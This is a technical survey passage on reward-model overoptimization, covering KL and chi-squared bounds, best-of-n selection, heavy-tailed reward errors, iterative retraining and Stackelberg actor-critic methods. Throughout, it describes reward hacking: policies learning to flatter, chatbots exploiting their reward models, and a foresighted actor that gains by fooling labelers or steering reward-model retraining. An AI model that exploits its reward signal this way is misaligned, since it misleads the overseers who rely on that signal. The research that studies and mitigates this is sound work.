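Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A change in style that affects neither reward still adds to the KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially and add little KL. A KL limit that works for one optimizer may therefore be wrong for another.

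The gold model is itself a learned reward model, so the experiment cannot show what happens when human labelers are systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for actors that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Labelers compare $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The new policy can use the results in any way,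 but its KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores the rewards must be at most $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ in true reward then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality for KL divergence. If $\mu$ is the average reward, then for any $t > 0$,

$$t\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

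Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ comes from counting answers. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of those $2pM$ answers. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Setting $m = 2pM$ gives the second limit, apart from the 1 inside the logarithm.

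With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the logarithm is $\log(600{,}001) \approx 13.3$. The bound on the gain reaches about $5.2\sigma$ at 13.3 nats from the reference policy, and moving farther cannot raise it. Doubling the data raises this threshold by 0.69 nats and the bound by only about $0.13\sigma$. To double the bound, a developer would need about $6 \times 10^{22}$ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. With the smallest reward models and noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between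 the two logarithmic forms from those ten models. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer with the larger reward models.

These fits support the slow growth with data more strongly than they support the figure of 13.3 nats. The largest search chose among 8,192 answers, which amounts to only about 8 nats. The right value of $p$ is also unclear, because in a real dataset it has to represent how well comparisons on some prompts generalize to others.

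A distance of 13.3 nats is not safe either. In the three-answer example, as the policy tilts toward the learned reward, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 0.22 nats. The theorem assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that labels are wrong only at random, whereas labelers in the example consistently prefer flattery. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use the best possible estimate of each reward given the data. With such an estimate, the true reward levels off without ever declining.

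### Why a KL limit can fail

A KL limit controls the gain from errors only if very large errors are sufficiently rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if learned scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average learned reward while their KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function of $t$.

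Suppose a score under the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t \ge 1$. The average score is 1.5, and a score above one million has probability $10^{-18}$. A new policy raises that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score is higher by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If scores under the reference policy were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

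The change adds little KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making the extreme answers $10^{13}$ times more likely gives each of them a log ratio of about 30 nats, but they still make up only one in 100,000 of the policy's answers. Because they are so rare, the policy's true reward also hardly changes if true rewards are bounded. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title refers to this combination of an enormous learned reward and no real improvement over the reference policy.

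The researchers looked for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 answers from a language model, then searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. If a policy used the best sequence they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. That reward model was therefore hard to exploit in this way. But the test covered only two reward models, and light tails alone don't prevent exploitation. In the three-answer example, no error exceeds 8, yet the KL-penalized policy still ends up flattering when the penalty is weak.

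### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. If $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the factor by which the new policy makes an answer more likely, then

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

In the heavy-tailed example above, it is about 100 million.

Bakshi and Bose use this divergence to bound the difference between the true gain $\Delta$ and the apparent gain $\hat\Delta$, which is the gain in learned reward. With $e = \hat r - r$ for the critic error, the difference is how much the average error grows:

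$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,e\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big]$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error under the reference policy. We can subtract it because $w - 1$ averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, then gives

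$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \;\le\; \sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. No smaller bound in terms of these two quantities is possible, because the two sides are equal when the reward model overrates each answer in proportion to $w - 1$.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar bound from the correlation $\rho$ between learned and true reward under the reference policy. If $g$ is the apparent gain in standard deviations of the learned reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, then

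$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the learned one and train the policy for the worst of them. This gives a tighter guarantee:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

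We can try all three bounds on the three-answer example, where $\sigma_e$ is 0.253 and $\rho$ is 0.70. The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is 9.1 for an actor that always gives the good answer and 999 for one that always flatters.

| | Always give the good answer | Always flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| Guaranteed gain from the error spread (Bakshi and Bose) | 0.14 | −5.09 |
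| Guaranteed gain from the correlation (Laidlaw and colleagues) | 0.35 | −6.40 |
| Guaranteed gain from the robust version (Liu and colleagues) | 0.46 | −5.09 |
| Actual true gain | 0.91 | −5.09 |

Every bound certifies the good policy but not the flattering one, even though the flattering policy has the higher learned reward. Each bound depends on the overall size of the reward model's errors, but not on which answer the model misjudges.

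*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting. The paper adds chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With this change, the data only have to cover the policy that the developer hopes to match, as with the pessimistic methods described earlier.

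These guarantees cover only small movements from the reference policy. For any two policies, $\chi^2 \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$. At a KL of 13.3 nats, the useful budget for 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is therefore at least 775. Even if the apparent gain were 5.2 standard deviations, guaranteeing a positive gain in true reward would require a correlation of about 0.99998 between learned and true reward.

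Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. In four of them the agent acts over many steps, so the theory requires comparing the states and actions that policies reach, not just their choices in each state. For example, giving slightly less insulin at every step can eventually produce very different blood sugar levels. In the insulin simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72,600. A KL penalty on individual choices gave about −73,400. Penalizing divergence in the states and actions reached gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared, so most of the improvement came from changing what the penalty compared rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. In language-model training, where the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, and the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs.

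For these results, the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength for each method. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the correlation setting that gives the best worst-case return. As expected, their policies have better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, because they are trained for worst-case return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They also offer a version that considers only rewards built from known features, since a worst case over all correlated rewards can include implausible ones.

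### Best-of-256

The chi-squared bound shows why choosing the highest-scoring answer is risky even with a good reward model. Suppose a policy generates 256 answers with normally distributed learned scores, and learned and true reward have a correlation of 0.9. The error spread is $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ in units of the learned score's standard deviation.

The highest of 256 scores is about 2.8 above the average. Choosing it puts all the probability on one of 256 equally likely answers, so $\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sqrt{255} \approx 16$. The guaranteed gain is therefore

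$$2.8 - 0.44 \times 16 \approx -4.1$$

In the worst case, the reward model scores 255 answers almost exactly right and the remaining one about 7 too high. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true reward, the expected true gain is $0.81 \times 2.8$, or about 2.3. The same reward model can therefore produce a large gain or a large loss, depending on how its errors are distributed.

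Drawing more samples raises the typical gain but worsens the guarantee, which is slightly above zero with 16 samples and about −11 with 1,024. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guarantee for choosing the single top-scoring sample falls without limit as the number of samples $N$ grows, if the highest score grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. For normally distributed scores, the highest score grows only like $\sqrt{\log N}$.

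Selecting less aggressively can restore the guarantee. If the policy picks at random from the top fifth of the 256 answers, the apparent gain is about 1.4 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 2, so the true gain is at least 0.5. But the typical gain falls from 2.3 to 1.1.

Bakshi and Bose derive the best possible rule of this kind. It gives each answer a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and zero weight below the cutoff:

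$$w = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat r - c}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen so that } \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sigma_e$$

When the error spread is known, this rule has the highest worst-case gain. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the learned scores, no rule can guarantee any gain, and the policy should not use the scores.

### Robots that search against a learned score

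Bakshi and Bose tested these ideas on the plan-searching robots described earlier. At each step, the robot scores 256 possible plans over the next 20 steps and performs the first action of their weighted average. A "hard" search puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring plans. The table gives true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search, true reward | Hard search, learned score | Search with the calibrated rule |
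|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 356 | 539 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 504 (11/20) | 840 (50/50) |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 216 (0/20) | 852 (50/50) |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 436 (15/20) | 959 (50/50) |

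Hard search against the learned score did worse than the cloned policy in every row. The largest loss was the failure with human labels described earlier. In most rows, search improved on the cloned policy when it used the true reward, so the search itself did not cause the loss. Hopping is an exception, because a plan that looks good for 20 steps can make the robot fall later. Learned scores helped in another task, opening a window, where hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

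Within each task, the change in true return closely followed $ad - bd^2$, the same shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. When $a$ was negative, even a gentle search lowered the true return. On the drawer task, $a$ became positive at about 1,200 simulated labels.

The calibrated rule in the last column estimates the error spread from 100 pairs of the robot's own candidate plans. If the learned score orders a share $c$ of the pairs correctly, the rule estimates its correlation with true return as

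$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

For example, 86 correct pairs out of 100 suggest a correlation of about 0.9. With the rule in place, the robot opened the drawer in every run. When it used the human-trained scorer, it did so without any search, because the scorer had failed the check. The rule therefore protected the robot from a bad reward model but could not make that model useful.

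Without this calibration, chi-squared weights helped on some tasks but not others. In hard search, they raised the return for running from 262 to 364, and averaging five scorers raised it to 485. On the drawer task with simulated labels, 5 of 10 runs succeeded, about the same rate as with standard weights. At equal distance from the original plans, the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns, which suggests that chi-squared weights help mainly by keeping the robot closer to those plans.

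Most of the calibration pairs came with true rankings that a real robot would not have. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer also ranked the calibration pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings it succeeded in all 10, though it barely searched. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, so it could not replace the ranked pairs. Labels on the planner's own behavior helped more. When half of the 500 simulated drawer labels covered the planner's trajectories, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834.

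### Does a fixed objective require limited capability?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a limit on optimization is unavoidable if the objective is fixed. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They ask how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe when a highly capable agent knows its environment and fully maximizes the objective.

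They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V$. The threshold lies between two reference points. The higher one is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the environment or human preferences, such as an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower one, $u$, is roughly what a capable agent would achieve by maximizing a reward unrelated to human preferences. To stay above the threshold, the learned reward must contain at least

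$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{u} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-u}\right) \ \text{bits}$$

of information about the true reward. Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome.

With $V = 0.5$ and $u = 0.001$, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a thousand, the objective needs at least 4,000 bits, and if it is one in a billion, at least 4 billion. The requirement grows as $p_{\text{att}}$ falls because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can reach at least one of them in most environments. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so 300,000 labels alone could not be enough if $p_{\text{att}}$ were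 below about one in 75,000.

Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a limited agent that incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If some uninformed policies are better than others in the actual environment, then for any positive amount of information there is a learned reward and a penalty strength with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policies. The theorem doesn't identify the right penalty or guarantee that one exists for a reward model that a developer already has.

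One of the argument's strong assumptions is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have more structure. If true reward were a weighted sum of three known features, about 30 bits could specify all three weights to one part in a thousand, and those weights would determine the reward of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, but the groups must still be independent. They leave more realistic generalization to future work.

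The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of what the agent can attain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give reasons to doubt that preferences are fully independent of the world. People have changed their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to want things that their environment provides, such as oxygen. But these reasons concern the world as it is, and a very capable agent might reach outcomes far outside it. This second paper measures catastrophe differently, by how far the agent's performance falls from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. On that scale, a robot that breaks a vase does harm but does not cause a catastrophe.

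In addition, the learned reward must not depend on the environment except through the true reward. Developers usually violate this condition because they collect comparisons on outputs their models produce, which concentrates the data on attainable outcomes. A reward model also inherits information about human preferences from the text used to train its underlying language model, so counting comparison labels underestimates how many bits it may contain.

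The bound is weak for a chatbot answering one known prompt. The model can produce any answer, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is 1 and the requirement is only about 4 bits. The bound becomes demanding for an agent that faces many unfamiliar situations, if judgments about one situation give little information about the next. Even then, the bound assumes that the agent fully maximizes its objective. Developers usually stop training well short of that and deploy the model with frozen parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

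The theorem therefore shows that a reward model's accuracy in familiar situations is not enough for a very capable agent in a world where preferences generalize poorly, but it doesn't show that every fixed reward model will lead to catastrophe under strong optimization.

### What a developer would have to measure

| Result | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Curves of Gao and colleagues | True scores at several distances, with the same optimizer | Locating the peak may require going past it |
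| Data limit of Aouad and colleagues | The spread of true rewards and the value of $p$ | $p$ has no direct counterpart in a real dataset |
| Chi-squared bounds | The divergence, and the error spread or correlation under the reference policy | Rare, large errors are easy to miss |
| Information bound of Marklund and colleagues | Attainability and information about preferences | No established way to measure either for a real agent |

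The chi-squared bounds come closest to practical use, but rare errors make the error spread hard to estimate. In the three-answer example, a sample of 300 answers from the reference policy will probably contain no flattery, so the measured error spread would be zero. Such a sample shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 1% of answers are misjudged. If errors can be as large as 8, the spread could still be about 0.8. That is more than the learned reward's standard deviation of 0.31, so the developer could not certify any gain.

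The divergence can also be hard to estimate. A language model gives the exact probability of any answer it produces, so developers can compute the ratio $w$ for each sampled answer, but a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate the average. For robots, a separate network has to estimate the ratios. Liu and colleagues found that when this network had too little training, policies visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Bounds based on the reference policy's behavior don't apply in those situations.

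If people can reliably rate the actor's current answers, a developer can estimate the actor's average true reward without these bounds. In the three-answer example, true rewards lie between −5 and 1, so the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of at most 0.15. The bounds are most useful before the actor moves, when it has not yet produced the answers people would rate.

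## What changes when the critic keeps learning

Developers can use people's ratings of the actor's current answers both to measure its true reward and to retrain the reward model. Retraining fits the reward model to the current policy's behavior again, which restores a premise of the convergence proofs that freezing the model had broken. The proofs also assume that the learner receives true rewards, and this premise is harder to restore because doing so depends on where the new training data come from.

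### Convergence on a changing reward

*Finite-time Convergence Analysis of Actor-Critic with Evolving Reward* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2025) studies how fast a reward can change before an actor-critic method stops converging. In the paper's algorithm, the actor's parameters $\theta_t$, a linear value critic and the reward's parameters $\varphi_t$ all change at every step, and the reward's parameters can follow any update rule. The step sizes of the actor and the value critic shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The proof assumes that the policy explores enough to determine the critic's weights, and that small changes in the parameters cause only proportionally small changes in expected reward. The analysis allows a KL penalty, which Konda and Tsitsiklis's setting does not.

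Let $F_T$ be the reward's mean squared step, $\|\varphi_{t+1}-\varphi_t\|^2$, averaged over the second half of a run of $T$ steps. The theorem bounds the actor's squared gradient, averaged over the same steps:

$$\frac{2}{T}\sum_{t=T/2}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta J_{\varphi_t}(\theta_t)\|^2 \;=\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + F_T\sqrt T + \sqrt{\frac{F_T}{T}} + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $J_{\varphi_t}$ is the expected return under the reward at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the error that remains when the value critic's features are fitted as well as possible. The critic's own error has the same bound. If the reward doesn't change, $F_T = 0$ and the rate is $1/\sqrt T$, the best known for a fixed reward. According to the theorem, the rate is the same for a changing reward if $F_T$ is at most of order $1/T$. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reward can change on the same timescale as the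 actor, in bounded steps that also shrink like $1/\sqrt t$.

That conclusion is too strong for a reward that never settles. Suppose the actor sets the angle $\theta$ of a dial, and its expected reward is $\cos(\theta - \varphi)$, which is highest when the dial points to $\varphi$. At step $t$, $\varphi$ turns by $0.1/\sqrt t$, always in the same direction, so $F_T$ is of order $1/T$. The actor moves by $1/\sqrt t$ times its gradient, $\sin(\varphi-\theta)$. It moves as fast as $\varphi$ only when the gradient is 0.1, so it settles into a constant lag, and its squared gradient stays at 0.01 however long training runs. The policy randomness that the theorem requires changes the size of the lag but doesn't remove it. If $\varphi$ turned by $0.1/t$ instead, the lag would shrink to zero. For the lag to vanish, then, a reward that keeps moving has to become ever slower relative to the actor, much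 as the slow component does in the two-timescale proofs.

The actor converges more easily when the reward changes slowly, but to stay accurate, the reward model has to change quickly and correct exploits before they spread.

The gradient in the theorem is also computed on the current learned reward, and the theorem does not show that this reward approaches the true one. A reward model that slowly shifted from scoring correctly to rewarding flattery, and then stopped changing, would meet every condition, and the actor would learn to flatter.

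### Who should anticipate whom

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice and the other (the follower) responds as well as it can, so the leader should choose with that response in mind. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, treat the actor and the value critic as such players. If the actor leads and $w^*(\theta)$ is the critic's best response, the actor should follow the total derivative of its objective:

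$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}$$

Ordinary actor-critic methods use only the first term, so they treat the critic as fixed. In a small example from the paper, the actor chooses a number $\theta$ with true reward $-\theta^2/5$, and the critic scores it as $w\theta$. The critic's score equals the true reward for the current action when $w = -\theta/5$. If the actor treats $w$ as fixed, the slope of the score is $-\theta/5$, half the true slope of $-2\theta/5$. The second term adds the other half. In simulation, the ordinary updates cycled around the solution before reaching it, while the updates with both terms did not cycle.

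Zheng and colleagues let either player lead and prove that training converges to a suitable equilibrium if it starts close enough. At such an equilibrium, the leader's total derivative and the follower's gradient are both zero, and the second derivatives confirm that each player is at a strict local optimum. The theorem does not show that training will get near such a point or that the policy there is good. Even the small example does not meet the strict condition at its solution, because every $w$ fits equally well when $\theta = 0$.

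*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies the same idea to a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's answers. It treats the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. Ordinary training drops a term, which the paper calls parameter steering, that measures how producing an answer now will change the scores after retraining. If the labels are correct, retraining lowers the score of an overrated answer, so a foresighted actor discounts that answer in advance.

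The warmth model from earlier sections, which scores the ordinary, good and flattering answers at 0, $w$ and $3w$, shows the difference if we refit $w$ to the true rewards as the policy changes. Suppose the actor almost always gives the good answer, so $w$ is close to 1. To an actor that ignores retraining, replacing 1% of good answers with flattery looks like a gain of 0.02. Flattery spreads until it reaches one answer in 16, where $w$ falls to zero and the actor has no gradient left. The true reward there is 0.625. For a foresighted actor with a share $f$ of flattering answers and the rest good, the expected score after refitting is

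$$\frac{(1-16f)(1+2f)}{1+8f}$$

The first 1% of flattery lowers this by about 0.21, so the actor keeps giving the good answer and its true reward stays at 1. If the labelers preferred flattery, however, refitting would leave $w$ at 1, and both actors would end up flattering.

Gauthier and colleagues tested foresight on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, using a second small model as the labeler. Another model compared the results on 817 questions. One version queried the labeler about the candidate answers while choosing among them, and it won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The first version used more true labels than the method it was compared with, so foresight may not explain its whole advantage.

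Foresight can also work against the designers, because the steering term gives a bonus to answers that would lead the reward model to overrate them. When labelers are easy to fool, a foresighted actor gains more from fooling them than a short-sighted one does.

The reward model could lead instead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists an immutable reward model as an example of a credible commitment. A frozen reward model is therefore a leader, but its developers usually trained it without considering how the actor would respond. If we freeze the warmth model at $w=1$ and train with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the policy that maximizes this objective has a tilt of 2 and a true reward of −0.63. Freezing $w$ at about 0.43 would instead give a tilt of 0.85 and the peak true reward of 0.146. The smaller weight fits the comparisons less well but produces a better actor. To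 find it, though, developers would need to know the true reward of the policy that each weight produces.

Researchers have tried both orders, and both still require true labels. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes methods in which the language model leads, and Gauthier and colleagues cite work in which it follows. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "Stackelberg" for a different game, in which a second policy improves on the first one's answer.

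### Retraining in rounds

The most common way to keep a reward model current is to label the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts.

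By the end of the first round, the actor was severely exploiting the critic, and the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with every method of combining the labels, as long as each round restarted from the original supervised policy. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four.

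The best reward models were trained on the labels from all rounds. This gave them four times as many labels by the end, which would probably have helped wherever the labels came from. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number of prompts. Labels on an optimized policy's answers were therefore more useful than labels on the original policy's answers.

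Retraining the critic did not reliably repair a policy that had already exploited it. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average score from the gold model, which stood in for human labelers, never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimization had made the policy's answers less varied, so it was less able to find better ones. Restarting from the supervised policy avoided this problem but discarded any real progress the policy had made. The models were small, and the gold model labeled more consistently than a group of people would.

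Retraining on known exploits may not help against new ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counseling chatbot against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The learned reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. They then expanded the original 30,000 training examples with about 15,000 pairs showing the exploits they had found, retrained the reward model, and trained a new chatbot against it. The new chatbot also exploited its reward model, mostly in different ways. The two reward models had almost the same test accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%.

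These pairs contained no new judgments from psychologists. Each preferred answer showed none of the known exploits and had scored highly under the old reward model, so any error in that model not on the list of exploits could carry over.

Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's answers and looked for undesirable patterns that seemed to earn high rewards. It could then add a penalty for one such pattern, and a second model checked every later answer for all currently penalized patterns. With the original reward model, the final benchmark score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. The reward model stayed frozen, so the improvement came from the changing penalties. But this method can only respond to an exploit after it has appeared in several answers and a language model has recognized it.

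### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers sometimes have a rough reward function that is right about most situations. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to such a function instead of a whole new reward. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
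2. Sample its behaviour and that of a reference policy.
3. Ask which of the two is better in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

The fit keeps the correction small wherever the hand-written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the fit tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one. This suits the typical failure, in which the hand-written reward scores an exploit too highly.

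The researchers tested PBRR on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world. In the pandemic task, the hand-written reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when infections were low. PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. Several alternatives oscillated or got worse as they received more labels, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy.

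Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy stays the same for two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. In that case, the labels already compare the two policies, and the repaired reward agrees with the labels, so a policy worse than the reference could not be optimal under that reward. The proof assumes error-free labels on every possible pair of behaviours, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. The theorem does not strictly apply to the experiments, in which a program generated noisy labels from the true reward.

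The researchers then trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards without updating them further, as would happen if a developer stopped labeling. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, performance stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, it eventually got worse. There, the repairs had made the reward reliable only for the amount of optimization used during the repair rounds.

### Updating the judge without new labels

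Human labels are slow and expensive, so some methods update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, in which the reward model takes as input the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. R2M updates a small part of the reward model after every policy update. For each prompt, it takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains the reward model to score the first above the second. A second training term spreads out the scores of the answers to each prompt.

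On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 30.2% to 38.2%. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.8%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, so the states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

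This is a real improvement, but the method cannot detect when its top-scored answer is bad. In the three-answer example, a group containing all three answers would yield the pair "flattering over ordinary", and the update would widen the gap that misleads the actor. The accuracy gain doesn't rule this out, because a rare error barely affects accuracy. Letting the reward model read the actor's hidden states may also give the actor another way to influence its score, since training could favour hidden states that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues don't test for this.

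An updated judge can still fail. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator against a reward model and kept refitting that model to tell the generator's current output from real videos, and good real videos from poor ones. The benchmark's measure of how many videos contain substantial motion first rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate. It then fell to between 17 and 19 within 750 steps, as the generator learned to produce nearly static videos, which scored higher on consistency between frames.

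The version that stayed stable updated the reward model up to ten times for every generator step and also tied the generator to real videos. The generator got no extra reward for scoring above a real video for the same prompt, and a penalty kept its internal features close to that video's. After 600 steps the motion measure was still above 80. Su and colleagues did not train this version for longer, and it could also have collapsed later, since one of the runs that collapsed was still doing well at step 400. Their comparison suggests that frequent updates alone are not enough and that the actor may also need to stay close to a fixed source of real examples.

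### A critic that only chooses what to check

A learned critic can keep adapting without deciding what counts as correct. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, the critic is a language model that reads an answer and names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program would fail. An outside validator then checks that one point. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it passes, the generator earns 1. The two models therefore play a game:

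$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid y)}\big[R(y,c)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\kappa$ is the critic, and $R(y,c)$ is 1 if answer $y$ passes check $c$. An ideal critic always finds a flaw if there is one, so the generator can win only with an answer that has none.

An 8-billion-parameter generator trained with this method reached a factual precision (the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported) of 0.889 on eight-sentence biographies. Training that checked every claim reached 0.867 and used 5.7 times as many validator calls. Training against a frozen reward model reached 0.723, and the untrained generator scored 0.653.

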